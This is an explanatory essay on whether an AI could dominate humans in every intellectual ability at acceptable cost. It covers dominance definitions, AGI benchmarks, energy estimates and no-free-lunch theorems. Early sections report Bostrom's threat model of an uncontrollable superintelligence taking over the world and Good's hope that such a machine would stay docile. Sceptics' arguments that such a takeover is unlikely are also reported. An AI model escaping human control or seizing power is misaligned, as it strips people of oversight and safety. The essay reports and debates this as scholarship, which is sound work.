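# Whether AI Could Surpass Humans in Every Intellectual Ability at an Acceptable Cost in Energy and Money

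## The question and the case for answering no

Machines have long beaten people at some kinds of intellectual work, such as arithmetic and chess. Computer scientists, philosophers and technology writers disagree about whether a single artificial intelligence (AI) system could ever surpass people at every kind, and whether anyone could run such a system without using too much energy or money.

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, trace the idea of such a machine to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965 Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could then design an even better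 one, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good was hopeful about this, provided the machine was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. In the abstract of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) wrote that human survival depends on building one early.

The usual word today for such an AI is superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in his 2014 book of that name as an intellect that far outperforms people "in virtually all domains of interest". His earlier paper, *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, more specifically required the machine to far outdo the best human minds in nearly every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. In the book, Bostrom argued that people would find a superintelligence hard to control and that it could take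 over the world to accomplish its goals. Many scenarios of AI catastrophe, including human extinction, begin with such a machine. If nobody can build one or afford to run it, those scenarios appear to lose their starting point.

Good's "all" and Bostrom's "virtually all" set different tests. A machine that beat the leading specialist in every field except stand-up comedy would fail the first and pass the second. Three terms help distinguish such cases. A dimension of ability is one kind of intellectual performance that testers can score separately, such as proving theorems or recalling a conversation. The comparison class is the group of people the machine is measured against, who may be typical adults, the best expert in each field, or people working with tools. Dominance means scoring higher than the comparison class on every dimension, not just on average.

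### The systems and the units of cost

The strongest AI systems of 2026 are language models, programs that take in text (and often images) and write a continuation one fragment at a time. An agent is a language model with access to tools such as a web browser or a computer's command line. The model proposes an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as new text. This repeats until the model finishes the task or exhausts its budget.

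Developers train a model by repeatedly adjusting billions of internal numbers until its output improves. Running the finished model is called inference. A developer pays for training once and for inference at every use. If training costs $1 billion and customers give the model a billion tasks, training adds one dollar to the cost of each task. With ten billion tasks, it adds only ten cents. The inference cost of each task does not fall in this way as the number of tasks grows.

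Engineers call the amount of calculation "compute" and count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. FLOPS, with a capital S, usually means FLOP per second, a measure of speed. Similarly, the joule measures an amount of energy, and the watt measures the rate of using it, one joule per second. A kilowatt-hour, the unit on household electricity bills, is the energy a 1,000-watt appliance uses in an hour, or 3.6 million joules. A device that draws little power can still use a lot of energy if it runs long enough.

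Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, report that Frontier, the fastest supercomputer when they wrote, performed 1.685 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per second and drew 21 million watts, which is about 80 billion FLOP per joule. They estimate that the human brain runs on about 12 watts. Over a day, the brain uses 0.29 kilowatt-hours and Frontier uses 504,000. Frontier's power draw is therefore 1.75 million times the brain's, or a little over six orders of magnitude (factors of ten). This ratio compares only power use, and it is much harder to determine how much thinking each gets from a joule.

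Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists results from the weeks before the models' release in November. The models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, designed three working electronic devices from scratch, and in 30 hours formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means rewriting it so that a computer can check every line. Agents also do part of the work of building AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents complete 46% of the research tasks they are given that would take a person two to four hours. Success varies widely by task. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software. In the same month, the evaluation group METR judged that abilities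 relevant to AI research were rising fast and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

### The sceptical argument in six steps

Writers who doubt that AI will surpass people at everything start from different places. Put in order, their reasons make the following argument.

1. Intelligence has many dimensions, and no single scale ranks all minds from lower to higher.
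2. No single system can be best in all of these dimensions, because a design that favours one ability gives something up in another.
3. Matching the brain in other materials costs too much energy and money.
4. People extend themselves with tools, AI included, so the standard that a machine must beat keeps rising.
5. So no AI system will dominate people at an acceptable cost.
6. So a takeover by a superior machine is unlikely.

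The first premise has wide support, including from people who do not share the conclusion. In a recent philosophical defence of it, Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. They point out that there are a great many kinds of goal and environment, and no neutral way to weigh them against each other. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) also divides intelligence into parts, but for a very different purpose. It proposes ten cognitive faculties for tracking progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term that usually means AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks. On this account, a system that lags behind people in even one of the ten does not match the generality of human intelligence.

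The second premise draws on an analogy with engineering, where a tool that does many jobs tends to do each of them less well than a tool made for one. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) applies this to a system that must fold both proteins and laundry, and predicts that it will not fold proteins as well as a specialist system. However, the paper allows that a general system may recover the advantage by specialising internally, for example by passing each task to a dedicated sub-model.

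Any one of three of the four premises would be enough to establish step 5 if it held in full, so a critic has to answer all three. If trade-offs always leave people, and not just some other machine, ahead at something, then no system dominates people on any budget. If the energy required is out of reach, dominance might be possible and still never happen. And if people may use any tool, including the AI system itself, the machine has to beat opponents who can copy its answers. The remaining premise, that intelligence has many dimensions, is not enough alone, because a machine could lead on every dimension at once, just as a decathlete can win all ten events.

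Step 6 follows from step 5 only if a machine must dominate people, or come close, before it can take control from them. The argument's defenders seldom state this assumption.

### Who holds which step

No author known for this scepticism defends all six steps as stated above. The technology writer Kevin Kelly comes nearest, in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017). He notes that a squirrel exceeds people on one dimension because it can remember where it put several thousand acorns. He expects AI systems to exceed people on many dimensions, but writes that "no one entity will do all we do better". His claim about cost is narrower than step 3, since it concerns machines that think in a very human way and at human speed. He thinks such machines would need something like living brain tissue, and that the closer the tissue came to the real thing, the more economical it would be to make a human,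 which takes nine months. Kelly grants that he "could be wrong about these claims" and that the chance of a runaway superhuman AI is greater than zero. He compares the danger to an asteroid strike, which he thinks deserves some precaution but should not govern policy on everything else.

Stiefel and Coggan, of the NeuroLinx Research Institute in California, base their argument on energy. They start from a detailed computer simulation of mouse brain tissue and use a formula they call the Erasi equation to calculate that a superintelligence would need between a thousand and a trillion times the generating capacity of the United States. They conclude that an AI takeover is highly unlikely any time soon. Their claim is about present-day semiconductor chips. They do not rule out superintelligence in principle, and they suggest that machines made of organic molecules might one day be as efficient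 as brains.

The tools premise comes mainly from *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They observe that people today differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, yet can alter the planet's climate with modern technology, and are in a sense already superintelligent compared with those ancestors. They therefore think AI should be compared with people who use AI, and they doubt that it will be meaningfully more capable than such people. They call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They worry instead about power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment, and they seek safety by limiting how much power people give AI systems.

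In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Tim Dettmers (2025) bases his argument on the limits of hardware. Dettmers, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI known for methods of running language models on less memory, points out that computation is physical. A chip has to move data as well as calculate with it, and moving data takes more resources the farther it has to go. He adds that, as a general rule, equal steps of improvement need exponentially growing resources. If each step took ten times the resources of the last, the third step from now would take a thousand times today's. Better graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI calculation, used to offset that growth. Dettmers holds that their performance for the money peaked around 2018, apart from gains from one-off features that have since run out. In December 2025 he gave the strategy of building ever larger systems "maybe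 one, maybe two more years".

| Step | Kelly | Stiefel and Coggan | Narayanan and Kapoor | Dettmers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Many dimensions | Yes | Not used | Yes | Not used |
| 2. No system best in all | Yes | Not used | Not used | Only for factory robots |
| 3. Too costly | For human-like thought | Yes, with present chips | Not used | Yes, through diminishing returns |
| 4. Tools raise the standard | Not used | Not used; they count all humanity instead | Yes | Not used |
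| 5. No dominance at acceptable cost | Yes | Yes, with present chips | Yes, against people who use AI | Yes |
| 6. Takeover unlikely | Yes | Yes | Yes, if people limit AI's power | Rejects runaway self-improvement; does not discuss takeover |

Some of these positions conflict. Stiefel and Coggan estimate the energy a superintelligence needs by treating intelligence as the product of a very large number of computations and requiring the machine to exceed humanity by a factor of three. Kelly denies that any such quantity exists, so anyone who accepts his first premise cannot use their estimate unchanged. The positions also conflict over future AI progress. Dettmers expects large improvements to become unaffordable by about 2027, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, and their case does not depend on a slowdown.

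## What it means to be better at everything

Step 5 of the sceptical argument depends on the word "dominate", which can be defined algebraically. Suppose testers score every mind on the same n dimensions of ability, so that each mind's scores form a list (x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>, ..., x<sub>n</sub>). Mind A dominates mind B if A scores higher than B on every dimension, with no ties.

An AI could score 95 for mathematics, 90 for general knowledge and 40 for remembering past conversations, while a person scores 60 on all three. The AI has the higher average, 75 to the person's 60, but it is not better at everything, because the person scores higher for remembering past conversations.

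An average depends on how much each ability counts and on the units used to score it. If memory made up more than about 62% of the total, with the other two abilities sharing the rest equally, the person would have the higher average. If the testers reported the same memory results out of 1,000 instead of 100, the AI would average 195 and the person 240, although their abilities hadn't changed. Neither change affects dominance, which depends only on who is ahead on each ability. A dominates B exactly when A has the higher average under every possible weighting, including those that put all the weight on one ability.

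However, dominance depends on which abilities are on the list. Suppose the AI's memory score rises to 65, so that it dominates the person. If the testers then add a fourth ability, reading a friend's mood, and the AI scores 30 against the person's 60, the AI no longer dominates. Adding more abilities can't restore its dominance, because it will still be behind on mood. Removing or merging abilities can create dominance, however. With the original scores, a tester who averaged general knowledge and memory into one "knowledge" score would give the AI 65 and the person 60, and the AI would dominate on the shorter list.

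The more abilities on the list, the harder it is for an AI to lead on all of them. If an AI had a 99% chance of leading on each ability, independently of the others, its chance of leading on every one would be 90% for a list of ten, 37% for a list of a hundred, and about one in 23,000 for a list of a thousand. Real abilities are not independent, though, and the more closely they rise and fall together, the less the length of the list matters.

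### One scale or many

Kelly argues that no single scale of intelligence exists. He lists eight animals, among them a parrot, an octopus and a gorilla, and asks how anyone would rank them from least to most intelligent. He writes that zoologists have measures for many kinds of animal thinking, but no single measure that covers them all. He concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. By the definition above, people do not dominate even squirrels, because squirrels are better at remembering where they buried their acorns.

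Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that inventing a scale would not help. Someone could divide thinking into types of task, weight each type and combine the results into one number, but the number would depend on the model used. A system might score 3.56 on "Model X" and very differently on a roughly equally plausible Model Y. People also tend to choose tasks that favour themselves. They seldom include tasks they cannot do, such as detecting electrical fields in water or working out a hundred digits of pi in their heads. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI "strange intelligence" because its mixture of strengths and weaknesses is unlike the human one. They expect people to keep some advantages for as long as machines have a different architecture, but this prediction does not follow from the claim that intelligence has many dimensions.

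*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), makes this gap clear. It has no byline, but a reader's comment addresses the author as "Ed", presumably the Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten. He points out that a centre fielder in baseball needs several separate skills, including running, throwing and hitting with power. Every major-league centre fielder is far better than he is at all of them, so nobody has to weigh running against throwing to say who is the better player. Likewise, a machine that dominated people would be smarter than they are under any weighting of their abilities. "Smarter than humans" can therefore have a meaning even if Kelly's first premise is true.

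An earlier commenter objected that people know the component skills of a centre fielder but may not know those of intelligence as well. The objection is fair, because the baseball example shows that dominance makes sense once there is a list of skills, but it doesn't help us make that list for intelligence.

Psychologists have found that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Factor analysis is a statistical method for finding a few hidden quantities that could produce this pattern. Its best-known result is the Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, which *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) calls the most empirically validated model of human intelligence. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes the theory as having three levels, with a general factor called g at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning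 and memory in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom.

People can differ greatly in their individual strengths even if there is a general factor of intelligence, g. Suppose g has a correlation of 0.7 with each of two tests, and the tests are related only through g. Their correlation with each other is then 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and g accounts for 49% of the variation in each. The remaining 51% has other sources, so a person with a very high g will still score lower than somebody else on many tests.

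g summarises differences among people, and other kinds of mind need not follow the same pattern. A pocket calculator excels at arithmetic and can do nothing else. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that language models already score above the human average on IQ tests, but deny that this makes the models' intelligence as general as a person's. At best, they say, such tests correlate with a wider set of abilities in one species, humans.

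AI models resemble one another enough for a single scale to be useful. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, by Ilić and Gignac and by Ren and colleagues, which found that AI systems' capabilities correlate strongly with the compute used to train them. The research group Epoch AI gives each model a single score for overall capability. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, scores about 162. But such an index compares models only with one another, so the top model may still be worse than an ordinary person at something.

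The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a scale in 2007 that does not start from people at all. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, describe it as an agent's average performance over all tasks that a computer could set, with simpler tasks counting for more. In symbols, the score of agent A is

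Υ(A) = Σ 2<sup>−K</sup> × V,

where the sum runs over all the tasks, V is how well A does at a task, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the task. A task with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about a millionth.

This measure ranks every possible agent on a single scale, but it has two weaknesses as an answer to Kelly. The weights depend on the choice of programming language, because the length of the shortest program does. And the score is still a weighted average, like the 75 and 60 in the example above, so an agent can have the greatest general intelligence by this measure and still do worse than others at some things. Genewein and colleagues describe a theoretical agent called AIXI that has the highest possible score, but they note that a more specialised algorithm may beat it on a particular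 set of tests, and that AIXI is sure to do better only as the set becomes broader.

### The people a machine must beat

The choice of comparison group matters as much as the list of abilities. Suppose three specialists score (90, 50, 50), (50, 90, 50) and (50, 50, 90), and an AI scores 80 on everything. The AI has a higher average than any specialist and beats each of them on two of the three abilities, but it dominates none of them. It would dominate a typical adult at (60, 60, 60). To dominate all three specialists, it would have to beat (90, 90, 90), their best score on each ability. Dominating every member of a group means beating the group's best score on every ability, and those best scores can only rise as the group grows.

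Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, gives a practical reason to use a high standard. Employers fill most jobs with people who specialise in the work rather than randomly selected people, so an AI that is better at law than the average person could still be worse than a lawyer.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* uses a lower standard. It proposes testing a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, then reporting the percentage of them that the AI beats on each of the paper's ten faculties. It recommends looking at the whole profile, and the strongest profile it illustrates is an AI that beats everyone in the sample on all ten. Because the uncertainty around a sample's highest score is hard to calculate, the main text uses the 99th percentile instead. Even an AI that reached that percentile on every faculty would need further scrutiny, because no practical sample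 captures the full range of human ability.

Genewein and colleagues set a much stricter standard for superintelligence. The system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts may use only the technology of 2010, because the standard would otherwise rise as people's tools improved.

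Scores also contain measurement error, so a small lead may be due to chance. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) accounts for this by dividing the AI's lead over a team of experts by the standard error of that lead, which is the typical size of its random error. The AI counts as superhuman on a family of tasks if the result reaches a set threshold, such as 2. If the AI averages 82 and the experts average 78, it passes with a standard error of 1, since 4 ÷ 1 = 4, but fails with a standard error of 3, since 4 ÷ 3 is only about 1.3. The share of families on which the AI passes is its "coverage". The scale's definition of superintelligence requires full coverage, which is dominance with a safety margin.

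### How two definitions of AGI choose

Two influential definitions of artificial general intelligence make these choices differently. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates a system by its performance and its generality. A "Competent" system performs at least as well as the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, an "Exceptional" one reaches the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. The percentiles include only people who have the relevant skill, so a system's English writing is compared with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is superhuman at one task. A system that was superhuman across a wide range of non-physical tasks would be a superintelligence.

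Morris and colleagues think it impossible to list everything that a general intelligence could do, so instead of specifying the tasks, they propose a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks. If a system had to lead on every task, it could lose its rating whenever a new one was added. They avoid this problem by requiring a system to pass only a certain percentage of the tasks. They don't give an exact figure, but it would be very high, though probably not 100%. They reason that at some point any undiscovered failures would be too unusual to matter in practice.

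Their scheme has only two degrees of generality, narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised this in 2025 and proposed five levels, based on the number and variety of tasks a system masters.

Whether AGI counts as achieved depends heavily on such details. The September 2025 version of *Levels of AGI* still listed Competent AGI as "not yet achieved". A month earlier, the consultancy Forrester had defined AGI as software that pursues goals across domains and learns new skills. By that standard, Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* concluded in 2026 that AGI was here.

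Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They list ten broad abilities from CHC theory, measure each with tests adapted from those psychologists use on people, and weight them equally. The table shows two OpenAI models' scores out of 10 for each ability.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
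| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The two zeros for long-term storage mean that neither model could retain new information, such as what a user had told it the day before. GPT-5 is ahead of GPT-4 on seven abilities and tied on the other three, so it does not meet the strict definition of dominance, which requires being ahead on every ability. Economists would say that GPT-5 weakly dominates GPT-4, meaning that it is ahead on at least one ability and behind on none.

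Each score is capped at 10, so a model that masters school calculus and one that proves new theorems both receive full marks for mathematics. Even a total of 100% would show only that an AI had matched a highly proficient adult, not that it had surpassed people.

The equal weights have drawn criticism. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, points out that an AI scoring 90% for speed and zero for long-term storage would still get nine points from speed, and doubts that an AI unable to retain anything new should be called generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that an ordinary average lets an exceptional ability make up for a missing one. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, would give GPT-5 a total of zero. Hendrycks and colleagues had already noted that an AI could score 90% overall and still suffer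 from a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the whole profile of scores.

Their scores are now out of date. In August 2026, the newest model Hendrycks and colleagues listed on the project's website was still GPT-5, although several stronger ones had come out. The profile is good evidence that a model can get full marks in mathematics and none in long-term memory storage, but it is a poor guide to what today's best systems lack.

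### Games, coins and the weather

Some abilities have a best possible score. In noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), a player who makes no mistakes never loses, and two such players always draw. Many people can play perfectly, and no machine can do better. A machine therefore cannot be better than these people at every ability on a list that includes this game.

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), written for the research group AI Impacts, describes two reasons why an AI might be unable to do a task much better than people. The task may be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, as with noughts and crosses, or so hard that even a superintelligence would be bad at it.

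In the long run, nobody can guess the tosses of a fair coin correctly more than half the time, so people and machines tie. In the short run, some people will do better by luck. If a thousand people each guess a hundred tosses, about 28 of them will get 60 or more right. A machine that guesses exactly as well as they do will almost certainly score below the luckiest person. The definition of dominance therefore has to compare long-run average scores rather than a person's best score.

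Heninger and Johnson's main example is chaotic systems, in which small uncertainties grow exponentially until forecasting fails. They write that weather simulations become useless after about ten days, when a guess based on the local historical climate does better. If errors double every two days, making the initial errors a thousand times smaller extends the forecast by only about 20 days, because a thousand is roughly ten doublings. Quantum physics also limits precision, and no amount of intelligence can remove that limit.

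The simulations had a limit of ten days, but the final limit on prediction may be longer. Within that limit, a machine could predict better than people. It could also be better at predicting statistics, such as how often a place will have storms, since these often remain predictable when individual events do not. Heninger and Johnson add that single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically. It is an open question whether the whole brain does. If it does, some human behaviour may be impossible for anyone to predict, which would make it harder for a superintelligence to manipulate people precisely.

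All these limits apply to people as well. They prevent a machine from surpassing people at certain tasks, but they give people no advantage over it. For example, a person cannot forecast the weather a year ahead any better than a machine can.

### Being a friend and having a body

A machine can never be a human friend, but only because it is not human. Testers could score most of what a friend does, such as listening, remembering and giving good advice, without knowing whether a person or a machine did it. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* includes social cognition among its faculties for this kind of reason. Some people may value the fact that a person did these things above everything else. That is a good reason to want human friends, but it does not measure anyone's ability. Morris and colleagues similarly hold that a definition of AGI should concern what a system can do, not how it does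 it.

Morris and colleagues suggest that a superintelligence might have skills that people lack entirely, such as communicating with animals, and they count these as superhuman by definition. Such skills would make the machine more powerful, but they ought to count for little in judging whether it has surpassed people at what people do.

Testers can also build a task that a particular machine must fail. If a program always gives the same answer to the same question, they can run it in advance and reward only the opposite answer. A person who has seen the program's answer will win every time. If the list could include tasks like this, no such program could dominate anybody. A fair comparison therefore needs a list drawn up without looking at the machine's answers.

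Skills that need a body are harder to classify. Chilson and Schwitzgebel count grasping an object with five fingers among the capacities that require intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues started from a version of CHC theory with 16 broad abilities and dropped six that are physical or sensory, including motor skills, smell and touch. They did this because they want to measure a mind and not the quality of its sensors and moving parts. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same theory but gives sensory and motor skills half of the total score. A system that had no such skills but was perfect at everything else would score 50% on this measure and could score 100% on the one from Hendrycks and colleagues.

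It makes sense to separate thinking from physical machinery when asking whether AI could surpass people in every *intellectual* ability. Working out how to fold a shirt is intellectual, but having a gripper soft enough to hold it is not. The two cannot always be fully separated, because, as Morris and colleagues allow, a system may need experience of the physical world to do well at some purely cognitive tasks. Leaving out physical abilities also makes the test easier for machines, so passing it would not show that a machine can do everything people can. Still, physical abilities do not always matter for policy. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) points out that an AI could be a national security concern even if it fails to qualify as AGI because it cannot fold clothes or drive a car.

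### Three standards

These cases show three things people may mean by "better at everything". Strict dominance, the original definition, requires A to score higher than B on every ability. Dominance up to a ceiling requires the same, except that A and B may tie on an ability if both have the best possible score. Superiority in nearly everything that matters requires a clear lead on almost all the abilities of interest, and is close to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence.

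| Standard | If people already play noughts and crosses perfectly | If people stay ahead at one ability |
|---|---|---|
| Strict dominance | The machine fails | The machine fails |
| Dominance up to a ceiling | The machine passes by playing perfectly | The machine fails |
| Superiority in nearly everything that matters | Makes almost no difference | The machine passes, unless that ability matters a great deal |

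If step 5 of the sceptical argument refers to strict dominance, it is true, because no machine can beat a person who plays noughts and crosses perfectly. But this version is too weak to support any further conclusion, since it would still be true if a machine outperformed every scientist, general and novelist but could only draw at noughts and crosses.

Dominance up to a ceiling is the fairest reading of Good's "all the intellectual activities". To show that no machine will meet this standard, a sceptic has to name an ability at which machines will always fall short of the best possible score, and explain why they will never overtake people at it. A long list of abilities does not explain this, as the example of the centre fielders shows.

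Superiority in nearly everything that matters is the easiest standard for an AI to meet and the hardest for a sceptic to rule out, because an AI could meet it even if humans kept a lasting advantage in one ability. It is also the vaguest standard, since two people who agree about every test result can disagree about whether an AI has met it if they care about different abilities or interpret "nearly" differently.

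Kelly predicts that no one entity will outperform people at everything they do. Taken literally, this rules out only strict dominance, so it would hold even if machines merely tied with people at easy games, but he clearly means that people will remain well ahead at many things. He thinks that whatever makes a mind better at one kind of thinking makes it worse at another, a reason that does not depend on which abilities are listed.

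## Whether one system can be best at every task

Kelly bases this view on an engineering maxim: "You cannot optimize every dimension." He compares a general mind to a Swiss army knife and expects specialised agents to outperform it. His evidence is that, after 200 years of industry, physical machines as a class run faster, lift more and cut more precisely than any person, yet no single machine beats even an average person at everything that person does.

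Kelly's maxim compares a general machine with specialised machines, whereas step 5 of the sceptical argument compares a machine with people. Suppose ability grows with the resources spent on it, and each person has 100 units to divide among ten abilities. An all-rounder puts 10 into each, and a specialist puts all 100 into one. A machine with 2,000 units can put 200 into each ability, so it beats the all-rounder and all ten specialists at everything. The maxim still holds, because another machine with 2,000 units could put them all into chess and beat the first machine at it. In general, if there are n abilities and the best human specialists each put b units into their own, a machine needs more than n × b units to beat them all. On these assumptions, a machine could surpass people at everything, but it would need a lot of resources. It could need fewer than this estimate if one resource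 serves several abilities, or more if machines use resources less efficiently than brains do.

Physical machines are also a poor guide to software. The weight that steadies a crane under a load would stop it from climbing a ladder, because the crane has only one body. But a computer can store thousands of programs and run whichever one it needs, so playing chess well does not have to make it worse at translation.

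*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, by Judah Goldfeder, Yann LeCun and two colleagues, defends Kelly's maxim in more technical terms but does not support his conclusion about people. The paper describes people as specialists too, whom evolution shaped for the tasks that mattered to their survival. Even Magnus Carlsen, often called the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since an easily written program can beat him. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that the brain is general because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have limited time, memory and attention, and so can handle only a tiny share of possible problems. If so, a machine can surpass people without being good at everything imaginable. The paper proposes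 that the field aim for AI that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt only that a single model will be the best machine for every task.

### The no-free-lunch theorems

Goldfeder and colleagues rely partly on the "no free lunch" theorems. The physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert published a version for machine learning in 1996, and he and William Macready published one for search in 1997. According to the learning version, every algorithm is equally accurate on cases it has not seen when its accuracy is averaged over all possible problems.

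The smallest example has two inputs, a and b, and an unknown rule that gives each the value 0 or 1, so there are four possible rules. A learner sees the value at a and guesses the value at b. One learner, Copier, always guesses the same value, and another, Switcher, always guesses the opposite.

| Value at a | Value at b | Copier's guess | Switcher's guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 (right) | 1 (wrong) |
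| 0 | 1 | 0 (wrong) | 1 (right) |
| 1 | 0 | 1 (wrong) | 0 (right) |
| 1 | 1 | 1 (right) | 0 (wrong) |

Each learner is right under two of the four rules. No learner can do better, because whatever value appears at a, one of the two remaining rules has a 0 at b and the other has a 1. The same is true of search. Whether someone looking for a 1 checks a or b first, they will find it on the first check under two rules, on the second under one, and never under the fourth.

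The tie depends on treating all four rules as equally likely. If the two rules with matching values each turn up 40% of the time and the other two 10% each, Copier is right 80% of the time and Switcher 20%. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) writes that he never meant to recommend the assumption of equal likelihood, which he uses as a tool for proving other results. He also warns that knowing some problems are more common than others is not enough to tell anyone which algorithm to use. Switcher would win if the rules with mismatched values were the common ones, because an algorithm does well when it fits the problems it is given.

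In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint give the exact condition under which all search methods perform equally well on average, when a finite set of rules are all equally likely. The set must be "closed under permutation", which means that for every rule in it, the set also contains every rule made by shuffling that rule's values among the inputs. For example, a set that includes "0 at a, 1 at b" must also include "1 at a, 0 at b". Photographs do not form such a set, because shuffling the pixels of a face produces static, and photographs rarely look like static. Igel and Toussaint report that the sets of problems people meet in practice are unlikely to satisfy the condition.

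*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) measures the structure of real problems by how far a computer can compress the data. Random data hardly compress. At most about one string of bits in 500,000 has a description 20 or more bits shorter than itself. Real data sets compress a great deal, and they share much of their structure. In one experiment, the researchers rearranged tables of data, including records of airline delays, into images and gave them to neural networks designed for photographs. The networks still fitted the correct labels more readily than random labels, although the tables had no spatial structure. This supports using one kind of learner for many real problems, though it does not show that the same learner is the best at each.

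The theorems also apply to people. A brain learns from examples, so its average performance over all possible rules would be no better than that of Copier or Switcher. The theorems rule out a machine that outperforms every rival on every conceivable problem, but they don't imply that people have an advantage over machines at the tasks people care about.

### A proof that machines cannot learn to think like people

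Trade-offs would hardly matter if nobody could train a machine to think like a person. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) say they have proved that this task is intractable, meaning that the resources it requires grow out of reach as situations become more complex. To illustrate such growth, when n is 60, a method that takes n<sup>3</sup> steps requires 216,000, while one that takes 2<sup>n</sup> steps requires more than a billion billion.

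The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Her data are pairs, each consisting of a situation and something a person might do in it, which she draws from a distribution called D. She wants a program A, no longer than a fixed limit, that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B<sub>s</sub>] ≥ |B<sub>s</sub>|/|B| + ε(n).

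Here, s is a situation, n is the length of its description, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B<sub>s</sub> is the set of behaviours a person might show in that situation. If three behaviours out of a thousand are human-like, random choice succeeds 0.3% of the time. Dr Ingenia's method does not have to work every time, and her program only has to beat that rate by a small margin, ε(n), which may shrink as the descriptions get longer, though no faster than some fixed power of 1/n.

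The proof that she will fail goes as follows.

1. In a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance, a solver receives samples from some source and a promise that one of two things is true. Either a short, efficient program predicts the source perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The solver must decide which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable.
2. Suppose Dr Ingenia has a fast learning method. Run it several times on the puzzle's samples.
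3. Test the resulting programs on new samples. If the best one clearly beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.
4. This procedure would solve the puzzle quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result. Therefore Dr Ingenia has no fast method.

van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system people build in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that only appears to think like a person. They add that building separate abilities and joining them would not help, because if both parts of the job were tractable, the whole would be too. In ScienceBlog's *Team claims human-level AI is impossible — ever*, van Rooij calls the pursuit of AGI a fool's errand, and her co-author Olivia Guest predicts that people would run out of natural resources long before they got close.

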